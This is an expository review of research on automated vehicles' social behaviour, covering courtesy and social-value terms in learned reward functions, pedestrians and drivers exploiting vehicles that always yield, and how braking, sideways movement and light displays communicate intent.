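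A wrong prediction could cause this indecision. In the cut-in example, the controller starts to merge because it predicts that the driver will ease off. If the driver holds speed, waiting becomes the better plan and the vehicle slows down. If the driver then hesitates, merging becomes the better plan again. Each decision is reasonable given the latest positions, but the vehicle looks indecisive to the driver in the next lane. Scarì and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the jerkiness could also have come from their changes to the controller. They gave it a more realistic model of how a car steers and retuned its reward weights for the new setting.

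The participants adapted in different ways after only 20 encounters each. Of the 13 who had noticed a difference, seven became more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance or letting the automated cars go first. Five took the initiative and sped up or overtook, in one case to avoid being affected by the other car's changes of speed. A controller with one fixed model of the driver would be wrong about at least one of these groups. Because the participants adapted, a smooth merge may also reflect the driver's effort more than the controller's skill.

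### What a simulator can show

In a linked simulator, researchers can repeat nearly the same merge hundreds of times with two people who can respond to each other, and compare it with merges in which software drives the other car. They can also record where people look and how safe they feel from moment to moment.

Drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them bolder. The virtual cars also had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see a car behind them. The headsets were tiring, and Scarì and colleagues suspect that people turned their heads less as the session went on. Small network delays may have altered the cars' positions when the drivers took control. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, with an average age of about 26, and many knew the field.

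On a real motorway, drivers often see a merging car early and adjust their speed or change lanes. In the experiment, cruise control prevented early speed changes and the motorway had only one lane, so every encounter had to be resolved at the last moment. This made the experiment a hard test for the controller, but not representative of typical merges.

The negative results apply to one controller from 2016 in one situation, and newer planners may do better. Scarì and colleagues don't generalise them to all automated vehicles, but they suggest that safety assessments should include the workload and perceived safety of surrounding drivers. Assessors would then have to decide how much extra monitoring by other drivers is acceptable. Human driving provides no obvious limit, since people also closely watch learners and vans with badly tied loads.

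## Courtesy and social preference when vehicles merge

Some participants in the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues complained of cars that "tried to get ahead". The controller they faced is rewarded only for its own car's driving, so making the other driver brake doesn't lower its reward. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues warn that better models of human drivers make this problem worse, because a planner that can predict who will give way can push in more often.

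They add a courtesy term, which charges the vehicle for the extra cost it imposes on another driver:

C = C_self + λ · max(0, C_other − C_alternative)

C_self is the vehicle's ordinary cost. C_other is the other driver's cost under the vehicle's plan, assuming that driver responds in the way that minimizes their own cost. C_alternative is the lowest cost that driver could otherwise have had, and λ sets the weight given to courtesy.

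In the earlier example of an automated vehicle moving in ahead of a driver, the vehicle's cost is 1 if it cuts in and 2.5 if it waits. The driver behind has a cost of 2 if the vehicle cuts in, because the driver has to ease off, and no cost if it waits. The courtesy term adds λ times the driver's cost to the vehicle's own. This raises the cost of cutting in to 1 + 2λ and leaves the cost of waiting at 2.5, so the vehicle waits once λ exceeds 0.75.

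In simulated lane changes, raising λ made the vehicle leave a longer gap when it merged, and the driver behind braked less. When that driver started out slightly faster, the courteous vehicle slowed down and merged behind instead.

### What the driver could otherwise have had

Sun and colleagues tried three versions of the alternative: the automated vehicle is not on the road, it does whatever suits the other driver best, or it carries on as it was. All three give the same result for a lane change, since the other driver would have continued undisturbed in each case.

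The baselines give different answers when a person wants to turn right into the path of an automated vehicle coming from the left. If the baseline is an absent or fully helpful vehicle, the person could have turned at once, so making them wait counts as an inconvenience and the courteous vehicle brakes. If the baseline is a vehicle that simply carries on, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so no inconvenience is counted and the automated vehicle goes first. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines who goes first, much as a right-of-way rule would.

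Sun and colleagues decided against adding the other driver's whole cost to the vehicle's own, because the vehicle would be penalized for costs it had not caused and might drive too cautiously. With the fully helpful baseline, however, their approach leads to the same choices as adding the whole cost. C_alternative is a fixed number at each planning step, and subtracting it from the cost of every plan doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. The max, which keeps the vehicle from being rewarded for leaving the driver better off than the alternative, has no effect here because no plan can improve on a fully helpful vehicle.

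### Learning the weight from lane changes

To test whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes from NGSIM's recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They fitted a cost function to 100 of them by maximum entropy IRL, once with the courtesy term and once without, and kept the other 53 for testing. To avoid summing over every possible trajectory, they approximated the cost around each recorded trajectory by a quadratic, for which the sum has an exact formula. This approximation treats each recorded trajectory as the best of those close to it.

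On the test lane changes, the trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is better evidence for the term than the improved fit on the training data, because adding a feature nearly always improves that fit. The learned weights are harder to interpret.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
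| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

Adding one feature cut the weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on jerk by a similar factor. The features also have different units, so the large weight on courtesy doesn't mean that drivers care more about others than about their own comfort.

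The courtesy term may also reflect self-protection. The closeness feature depends only on distance, so a car approaching fast from behind counts no more than one keeping pace at the same distance. The courtesy term depends on how hard the driver behind would have to brake, which even a selfish driver has reason to care about, to avoid being hit from behind. The same doubt applies to Huang and colleagues' finding that a feature for braking forced on others improved their predictions.

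Sun and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could be more courteous than human drivers, particularly when it has no passengers. They don't think engineers should necessarily copy the weight that people give to courtesy.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a more general measure of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. They express a driver's orientation as an angle φ and the driver's utility as

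utility = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other's reward

At an angle of 0°, a driver weighs only their own reward, and at 90° only the other driver's. At 45° they weigh both equally, which psychologists call prosocial. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are individualistic, with an angle near 0°.

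Suppose drivers A and B are approaching the point where their lanes merge. If A goes first, A's reward is 4 and B's is −3, because B has to brake hard. If A yields, A's reward is 1 and B's is 2.

| Angle φ | Utility of going first | Utility of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 4.95 | −0.71 | Go first |
| 0° (selfish) | 4 | 1 | Go first |
| 31° | 1.89 | 1.89 | Either |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0.71 | 2.12 | Yield |
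| 90° (altruistic) | −3 | 2 | Yield |

The switch occurs where 4cos(φ) − 3sin(φ) = cos(φ) + 2sin(φ), which gives tan(φ) = 3/5, or an angle of about 31°. Below 90°, dividing the utility by cos(φ) gives own reward + tan(φ) · other's reward, so tan(φ) is equivalent to the courtesy weight λ whenever the max has no effect. The threshold of 0.75 in the cut-in example corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Unlike the angle, the courtesy weight can't describe a competitive driver, because λ is never negative.

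### Estimating the angle from a car's movements

Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from NGSIM recordings with maximum entropy IRL. To predict what several drivers will do together, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Unlike Sadigh and colleagues' controller, this approach has no fixed leader and follower, so it suits merges where nobody clearly has the first move. Letting each simulated driver respond to the others in turn could take too long, so they combined the conditions that every driver's best plan must satisfy and solved them together. Each driver's plan in the solution is the best only among similar plans.

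An automated vehicle has to infer another driver's angle, so it tests candidate values. For each angle, the program predicts the other car's trajectory and compares it with the actual trajectory. A closer match makes the angle more likely. In a second version, the program uses the maximum entropy model and measures how close the observed driving is to the best driving available for each angle.

In the example, the maximum entropy model gives a selfish driver a 5 per cent chance of yielding and a prosocial driver an 80 per cent chance. If the vehicle initially treats the two types as equally likely and then detects the driver yielding, the probability that the driver is prosocial rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

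The method works only while the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague at first, settled near the right value as the merging lane ran out, and drifted away afterwards. An automated vehicle would therefore have only a vague estimate early in the merge, when it has the most time to plan.

### Predicting 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM. In their baseline model, each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. The errors below are mean squared distances relative to that baseline.

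| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25 per cent gain is in squared error, which corresponds to about 13 per cent in distance. Most of the gain comes from the angle, and only about 5 percentage points come from the game itself. But any number that the program updates from a driver's latest movements would probably improve the predictions, whatever it represented. A better test of social preference would compare the angle with another quantity updated in the same way, such as the driver's weight on risk.

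Schwarting and colleagues describe a merge in which the estimated angle changed quickly. Two seconds in, the driver on the motorway appeared selfish and left no gap. By five seconds the driver had dropped back and appeared more prosocial, and after the other car had merged, the driver closed up and appeared selfish again. The angle may usefully describe what a driver is doing at the moment, but it is not a stable trait of the person.

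Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like decision making for autonomous lane change driving*, combined IRL with game theory but did not include social preference. In their planner, the vehicle moves first and the other driver responds, and a reward learned from NGSIM supplements hand-written costs for safety, comfort and efficiency. They compared its simulated lane changes and merges with those of 10 volunteers, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Average similarity was 0.62 to 0.69 without the learned reward. Adding it raised the average by only 0.02 to 0.06, and the ranges with and without it overlapped in all six comparisons, so most of the resemblance to human driving came from the hand-written parts of the planner.

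### Kindness, caution or haste

A driver may yield only out of fear of a collision. In the example, a prosocial driver yields 80 per cent of the time. A purely selfish driver who fears a close pass, and so values going first at −0.41 instead of 4, yields equally often. Observing more identical merges could not distinguish these two drivers. It would help to observe situations where yielding delays the driver but going first is safe, such as a stationary queue where a driver can leave a gap for someone waiting in a side street.

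Learning one reward function for all drivers makes the confusion worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward they learned at roundabouts is an average over all the drivers, and that they assumed each driver's preferences stay constant during the drive. If a model adds an angle to such an average reward, the angle has to account for every way in which a driver differs from the average, including being nervous or running late.

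Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers are more competitive than drivers already on the motorway (p < 0.002). Haste could explain this, since a merging driver is running out of road and has more to lose by waiting. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to judging drivers as altruistic or egoistic from driving data because behaviour depends heavily on how urgent the trip is. They prefer to count how often a driver violates other people's right of way, which requires no assumption about the driver's motive.

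Caution can explain much of why drivers yield. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) presents a model in which drivers have no concern for each other's rewards. Each simulated driver has a plan, watches the other car's movements to form a belief about where it will go, and changes the plan when the perceived chance of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. The thresholds shift slightly to reflect customs, such as the expectation that the car behind should avoid the collision.

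The model was fitted to nine pairs of people who had each faced 110 merging conflicts in a simple simulator. It reproduced who went first in most conditions, and its average gap was 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 for the people. In some pairs, one driver did nearly all the slowing down while the other hardly reacted. Giving the first driver a lower tolerance for risk was enough for the model to reproduce this behaviour, though an observer might call the first driver considerate and the second selfish.

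Participants had little opportunity to show courtesy in the experiment, because the researchers had asked them to hold their speed and avoid a collision. Neither car had the right of way, and nobody could steer. The experiment shows that yielding doesn't require altruism, but it doesn't rule out altruism in drivers. *Vehicle game lane-changing mechanism and strategy evolution based on trajectory data* analyses merging trajectories with an evolutionary game and also explains yielding as self-interest, with drivers on the main road giving way early to avoid a worse position later.

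A driver's motive for yielding may not matter for predicting the next few seconds, but it matters more when an engineer applies the estimated reward function to a new situation. A driver who yielded out of fear may not make room when doing so is safe but would slow them down. An automated vehicle designed to rely on courtesy would then wait for a gap that doesn't open.

### The drivers behind

Both methods usually weigh the vehicle's interests against those of one other driver. Suppose that yielding in the merging example also delays three drivers behind the vehicle, reducing each one's reward by 1. If all rewards count equally, going first scores 4 − 3 = 1 and yielding scores 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so yielding, which seemed considerate at 45°, now lowers the total reward.

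Sun and colleagues simulated an extreme case of courtesy. An obstacle blocks the automated vehicle's lane, so the vehicle has to use the oncoming lane, where a person is approaching. A courteous vehicle waits for the person to pass. When the researchers added a third car behind the vehicle and gave courtesy a high enough weight, the vehicle backed up to block that car from getting in the person's way. The vehicle was courteous only to the person, so it was not penalized for holding up the third car. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to everyone at once is difficult.

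### Cars that always give way

People may also take advantage of a very courteous vehicle. Adam Millard-Ball, a professor of environmental studies, made this argument about pedestrians in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians at a crossing usually give way even when they have priority, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking.

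If a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 10,000 by being hit, stepping out is the better choice only when the chance that the driver fails to stop is below one in 10,000. A car that always stops when it has the distance to do so removes that risk, so stepping out is always the better choice. Millard-Ball, then at UC Santa Cruz, thought this could help to make neighbourhoods more pedestrian-friendly, but that slow journeys in towns could also hold back the adoption of automated vehicles, according to the university. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that the effect depends on people being able to tell which cars are automated.

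*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested the argument with an online game in which a person and an automated car meet at a one-lane bridge. Participants played 20 rounds and earned more the faster they crossed. The car had the right of way in half the rounds but backed off if the person drove onto the bridge anyway. Of 18 people who met this car, 16 forced it back at least once, and all 16 did so again. Only 32 per cent of the group called their own driving fair. The results show that people who are paid to hurry and can't get hurt will exploit a car that always yields. Real traffic provides a much stronger deterrent than the game did.

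Evidence from real roads is suggestive but mixed. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others. A similar difference remained when the researchers compared cars travelling at similar speeds.

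These shorter gaps may not be more dangerous. The median driver cutting in front of a Waymo car was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for those cutting in front of human-driven cars, so the gap grew more quickly. Assuming median starting gaps and constant median speed differences, the two gaps would be equal after about 2.3 seconds. Gaps under 5 metres were also less common in front of Waymo cars, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent for human-driven cars.

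Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe intent, and that Waymo cars' longer following distances may themselves affect where people cut in. Drivers may also have learned, correctly, that these cars brake reliably. The researchers recommend that planners keep at least 2 metres of extra room, though this could give the next driver more space to cut in.

In a simulator study, *In the driver's mind*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) did not find that drivers exploited automated vehicles. Thirty people decided whether to overtake a slow car as another vehicle approached in the opposite lane. In half the trials they believed that an experimenter was driving the oncoming vehicle, although software controlled it throughout. Across more than 3,400 decisions, they were about as willing to overtake in front of an automated vehicle as in front of a supposed human driver (p = 0.29).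 The risk of a head-on crash may discourage people from relying on the other car to give way.

Mohammad and colleagues point out that two earlier studies found people accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles, but both had told participants beforehand how such vehicles behave. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, which depends on people knowing that the car will yield. Other research, reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024), suggests that only drivers who trust the technology follow automated vehicles more closely. People may therefore exploit these vehicles more as they become familiar with them, and short experiments with newcomers would miss this increase.

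Cooper and colleagues also tried a car that retaliates. If a person forced it off the bridge, it blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round and sounded its horn. Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car, 14 did so only once, compared with none of the 16 who bullied the car in the other group (p = 0.0016). To retaliate on a public road, the car would need to meet the same driver again and recognise them, and blocking the way would also delay everyone behind.

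*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) proposes deterring cut-ins. The system infers each driver's style from their movements, using a method closely related to IRL, and predicts how that driver would respond before choosing how the automated vehicle should protect its place in the lane. It worked in simulation, but the model leaves out the randomness of human behaviour. A driver who doesn't back down as predicted would move into a gap the automated vehicle is trying to defend.

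## How pedestrians and drivers read a vehicle's movement

Before people give way to an automated vehicle, or take advantage of one, they have to judge what it is about to do. A car without a driver cannot offer them eye contact or hand signals. Explicit gestures were rare in a field study of a crosswalk by Dey and Terken, which Sripada (2020) cites in *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent*. In that study, 96 per cent of pedestrians made no explicit gesture to drivers, and no driver gestured to them. Eye contact was more common in another study that Sripada cites, where 84 per cent of pedestrians sought it, although a pedestrian who looks at the driver is also looking at the car.

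Explicit signals, such as gestures and lights, inform others without changing how the sender moves. Implicit signals, such as slowing down, are movements that others can also read as signs of intention. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, note that researchers generally consider implicit signals more reliable, because a braking car is actually slowing down, whatever its lights show.

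### Predictability and legibility as formulas

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility by the direction of the observer's inference. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer quickly infer the goal. For example, when a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together, moving its hand straight there is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which bottle it will take. Swinging the hand out to the right is less expected but shows the target sooner.

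Both formulas use a cost function C, which describes what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low. The predictability of a trajectory τ is

predictability = exp(−C(τ))

This is the exponential rule of maximum entropy IRL, used here to model an observer's expectations. For legibility, the observer compares the possible goals. Let V_G be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The extra cost of the movement so far, if G is the goal, is

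E_G = C(movement so far) + V_G(from here) − V_G(from the start)

This is zero if the movement so far lies on the best route to G, and it grows with every detour. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for each goal is then

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−E_G)

where P(G) is the probability before the movement began. (The exact version adds up every possible way of finishing the movement, and the formula approximates that sum by the cheapest one.) Legibility is the probability of the true goal G*, averaged over the whole movement:

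legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t. In a ten-second movement, the first instant then counts ten times as much as the instant one second before the end, so a movement that reveals its goal only on arrival scores poorly.

### Why early braking is informative

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 50 metres from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for the first 2.5 seconds. During that time, it moves exactly like a car that will drive on, so a pedestrian who started with a 50 per cent estimate that it would stop has no reason to change it. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² from the start, it stops in the same place but takes 10 seconds instead of 7.5.

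In a hypothetical case, this early braking has an extra cost of 0.3 after 2.5 seconds if the car is going to stop, because the car loses time. If the car is going to drive on, the extra cost is 1.5, because the car has slowed down unnecessarily and has to speed up again. The exponentials of the negative costs are 0.74 and 0.22, so the pedestrian now puts the chance of a stop at 77 per cent. Early braking is informative because it would be wasteful if the car were not going to stop.

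We can compare the two stops at three moments in the approach, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, assuming the following later estimates.

| | Chance of a stop, early | Middle | Late | Legibility | Predictability, relative to the usual stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Early, gentle stop | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The early stop is more legible but less predictable. This difference depends on the observer's C, so a pedestrian from a town where everyone brakes early would find the early stop more predictable too.

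The robot experiments showed how hard it is to know how people expect a robot to move. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes online tests in which 432 recruits watched a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a person reach for one of two targets. People guessed the target sooner and more accurately from the legible movements, although the effect was small. The supposedly predictable movement matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. Five more people were asked how they expected the robot to move, and each gave a different answer. People have watched cars far more than robot arms, so they probably agree more about how a car should move.

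### When the car starts to brake

Tian and colleagues tested early braking with 30 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where participants can walk across a street projected on the walls and floor. A car with nobody at the wheel approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away. It braked from the start, held its speed for a while before braking, or did not brake at all. For example, when it started six seconds away at 40 km/h, it braked either from the start at 0.96 m/s² or after 3.4 seconds at 2.34 m/s². Participants crossed when they wanted to. In a second task, they stood still, watched part of an approach and judged whether the car was stopping for them.

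When the car started six seconds away, many people crossed almost at once, before they could see much braking. They did so in 66 per cent of trials with early braking, 60 per cent with late braking and 58 per cent with none, and these differences were not significant. The gap was large enough for these people that it hardly mattered whether the car would yield. Among those who waited, more set off before the car had stopped if it braked early, whereas they tended to wait until it had stopped if it braked late.

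Participants also recognised yielding better when the car braked early. However, they often mistook a slow car for a yielding one. When the car was six seconds away and travelling at a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90 per cent at first thought it was giving way, and when it was three seconds away, 65 per cent did. They corrected themselves as it came closer. An automated vehicle that slows down as a precaution in a residential street may therefore lead people to think they can cross.

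One cue that may explain these judgements is how the time to arrival changes. An observer can sense this time, which is distance divided by speed (d/v), from how fast the car's image grows. If the car holds its speed, the time falls by one second every second, a rate of −1. If it brakes at a m/s², the rate becomes

−1 + a·d/v²

At a rate of −0.5, the braking is just enough to stop the car where the observer stands. In the crossing example, both stops give this value once braking begins, but the gentle stop reaches it 2.5 seconds sooner. Tian and colleagues found that people were more likely to judge that the car was stopping when the rate was higher. At similar rates, people were still better at judging early braking than late braking, perhaps because they had watched the car slow down for longer.

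The formula also suggests why it helps to stop well short of the pedestrian. If a car will stop s metres short of the pedestrian and has x metres left to travel before it stops, the rate is −0.5 + s/(2x). With 10 metres left, the rate is −0.4 for a car that will stop 2 metres short and −0.25 for one that will stop 5 metres short, which is a clearer sign that the car will stop. This agrees with a field study by Risto and colleagues, cited by Sripada, in which pedestrians were comfortable crossing when drivers braked early, slowed considerably and stopped well before the crosswalk.

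### How hard it brakes

Late braking in the Leeds experiment was also harder, since the car had to stop in the same place. In *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal*, Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues (2019) varied the timing and force of braking separately and measured how quickly people noticed it. According to Sripada, people noticed soonest when the car was slow, braked hard and began braking late. People therefore detect one kind of braking most easily but feel most comfortable walking in front of another. The findings are compatible because a pedestrian who takes half a second longer to notice gentle braking still notices it sooner if it began two seconds earlier.

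A car's nose dips when it brakes. In *Implicit Communication of Automated Vehicles in Urban Scenarios*, Dietrich, Maruhn and colleagues (2020) tried exaggerating this dip or starting it before the braking. Sripada reports that these changes had little effect on when people crossed, and that participants disliked them because they expected the dip to match the braking. Braking hard and early, however, led people to start crossing sooner.

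Most of these experiments used simulators or videos. *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter, 2021) used a real car on a Nissan test site in Japan, where 24 employees and interns stood at the roadside. The car approached a zebra crossing at about 27 km/h and stopped in one of four ways. Either a driver braked normally from 30 metres away, or software braked steadily from 40 metres, stopped abruptly from 15 metres, or slowed to 7 km/h and then crept up to the line. Participants liked the abrupt stop least, but disagreed about whether a human or a computer was braking.

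On a winding stretch of the same site, participants could tell that a replayed human drive was more human than the software's paths. But they liked two of the software's paths about as much as the human drive, one near the middle of the road and one near the middle of the lane. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that a car does not have to drive like a human to be liked. Their participants worked for a carmaker and were told not to cross, so the ratings are weak evidence of what a pedestrian would do.

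### Moving sideways

A car can also communicate by moving within its lane. In an experiment by Fuest and colleagues that Sripada describes, drivers who had to show a pedestrian that they would not stop moved half a metre away from the pedestrian. Sripada tested such movements in an online experiment and kept the data of 638 of the 945 participants. Participants watched 28 videos of a car approaching at 40 km/h and held down a key while they felt safe to cross. The car moved sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, or not at all. In two of the four groups, it moved towards the pedestrian when it was going to yield and away when it was not. The other two groups saw the reverse.

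When the car moved sideways to signal that it was yielding, people in all four groups became more willing to cross. Both directions worked, so the movement can't have had a single natural meaning for everyone. Participants may have learned the code from repeated videos, in which the yielding car also braked. On the street, people would meet many makes of car, and the signal would help only if all of them used the same code.

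A car's sideways movement is easier to interpret where the road is too narrow for two oncoming cars to pass. A car gives the other driver room by pulling over towards its own kerb and takes that room away by moving towards the middle. *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Rettenmaier and colleagues in which drivers got through such a bottleneck more efficiently and safely when the automated vehicle they met moved sideways. A pedestrian on the kerb, however, would see a car that pulls over as coming closer.

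### A light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Developers have also tried external displays, which are lights, text or symbols that show people outside the vehicle what it is about to do. Researchers have mostly tested them with one pedestrian at a time. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested one display on 40 people, who each acted as a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist in virtual reality. The display was a band of cyan light around the car that pulsed slowly when the car was yielding.

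As pedestrians, participants had to cross a two-lane road. As drivers, they wanted to turn left at a junction without signs, where German traffic rules required each of three cars to wait for another. As cyclists, they rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. Each participant completed 18 trials, taking every role with and without the display at three levels of surrounding traffic.

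| Measure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers: seconds before entering the junction | 15.05 | 13.79 |
| Cyclists: seconds before entering the junction | 18.84 | 20.24 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The display had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups, partly because its effects on safety and trust did not differ significantly between them. However, such a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 40, and the display sped drivers up but slowed cyclists down. In two of the three traffic conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the display was on, which may have slowed them down. They also complained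 that the simulator's bicycle braked too slowly.

Colley and colleagues write that they left the display unexplained to find out whether people would understand it intuitively. But the introductory text in their appendix told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The results therefore show how people respond to a display whose meaning they know. Every automated car in the focal encounters also yielded, so nobody could make a mistake by trusting the light.

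### When displays help and when they conflict with movement

A display is most useful when movement carries little information. A moving car can slow down to show that it will yield, but a stationary car cannot. In the junction scenario, each driver would see the others waiting and could not tell who would move first. Slowing down before a turn is also ambiguous, because the car would slow down whether or not it was going to let a pedestrian cross.

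The light band in the experiment started to pulse only when the car had stopped, and participants said this was too late. One felt that cars with the display showed their intentions later than cars without it. Colley and colleagues recommend a signal three to five seconds before the car arrives. Sripada cites two earlier studies in which pedestrians were willing to cross once a display had shown the car's intention, even before the car began to brake. An earlier display gives pedestrians more information beyond what they can see from the car's movement, but leaves them less movement to check it against.

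A faulty display can outweigh what a pedestrian infers from a car's movement. Suppose a car keeps its speed for so long that, judging by its movement alone, it is 20 times as likely to drive on as to stop. Its display wrongly shows that it is yielding, and the pedestrian has learned that such displays are right 99 times out of 100. Combining the two gives odds of 99 to 20 in favour of a stop, so the pedestrian is 83 per cent confident that the car will stop. A pedestrian who thought the display no better than chance would be only 5 per cent confident. Because pedestrians trust displays more as they become more reliable, each remaining failure becomes more dangerous.

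Real pedestrians may not weigh evidence in this way. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect of a display depended on the car's distance and deceleration, so people don't ignore the movement. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) nevertheless warns that people who trust displays too much may pay too little attention to the car's movement. According to this review, pedestrians understood flashing headlights as a sign of yielding better than they understood novel light bands. One safeguard would be to turn on the display only after the car has begun to brake, although pedestrians would then see the signal later.

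### Why a learned reward can lose the cues

Human drivers produce many of these cues, but a planner trained on their recordings may not, because IRL reproduces only the features in its reward function. Suppose these are speed, gap and jerk, and that drivers who are about to turn left drift half a metre to the left beforehand. The drift barely affects speed or gap, and it adds a little sideways jerk. The fitted model can match the drivers' average jerk without drifting at the right moment or in the right direction. If the planner then picks the trajectory with the highest reward, it will approach in a straight line, because the extra jerk from drifting lowers the reward and nothing in the reward function offsets it.

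The learned reward is more likely to preserve early braking, since a comfort feature favours gentle stops. But a planner using this reward would brake just as early for a red light at an empty crossing as for a person deciding whether to step out, because none of the reward's features depends on what other people can infer from the vehicle's movement.

Engineers could add the legibility score as a feature and learn its weight from recordings. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest also using IRL to learn the observer's cost function C from movements that the observer demonstrates. The learned function would describe what people expect, and the robot could deliberately depart from those expectations when it needed to make its goal clear.

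### A planner that learned how drivers show their intentions

Liu and colleagues built these cues into the set of candidate trajectories. They studied drone footage of 268 encounters between left-turning drivers and oncoming traffic at a junction in Tianjin. The turning driver went first in 136 encounters and yielded in the other 132. Drivers who went first moved over and began to steer before the stop line, then turned directly. Those who yielded drove straight some way into the junction before turning.

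The planner receives the decision to go first or yield from a separate program. If the car is to go first, the planner generates approaches in which the car is offset sideways and turned at the stop line, up to the largest offset and angle that the human drivers showed. Inside the junction, it keeps the candidates within two standard deviations of the human drivers' average sideways position at each point, with the average and standard deviation calculated separately for going first and yielding. This range would include about 95 per cent of drivers if their positions followed a normal distribution.

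Maximum entropy IRL then learns a reward function for choosing among the remaining candidates. Its features are lost speed, jerk and the difference between the two cars' arrival times at the point where their paths cross. The reward function does not need to represent the cue because every candidate already contains it.

Liu and colleagues compared this planner with one that used the same kind of IRL and had access to the decision, but did not restrict the candidates.

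| Measure | With the learned cues | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per scene | 273 | 581 |
| Calculation time (s) | 0.079 | 0.134 |
| Error after five seconds, going first (m) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Error after five seconds, yielding (m) | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Road area used, relative to human drivers (%) | 77 | 67 |

The improvement was largest for yielding, where the drivers took a path that speed and comfort give little reason to choose. On a measure of total sideways offset, the planner averaged 0.64 and the human drivers 0.75, so its cues were slightly weaker.

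Fourteen drivers then met both planners in a simulator, in 20 encounters each. The drivers went straight on while the automated car turned left. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how clearly the car showed its intention was 5 with the learned cues and 3 without them. Drivers also said they understood the intention earlier with the cues. These ratings measure how clear the car seemed, and a driver could find it clear but still misread its intention. The statistical tests treat the encounters as independent, although each driver contributed many of them.

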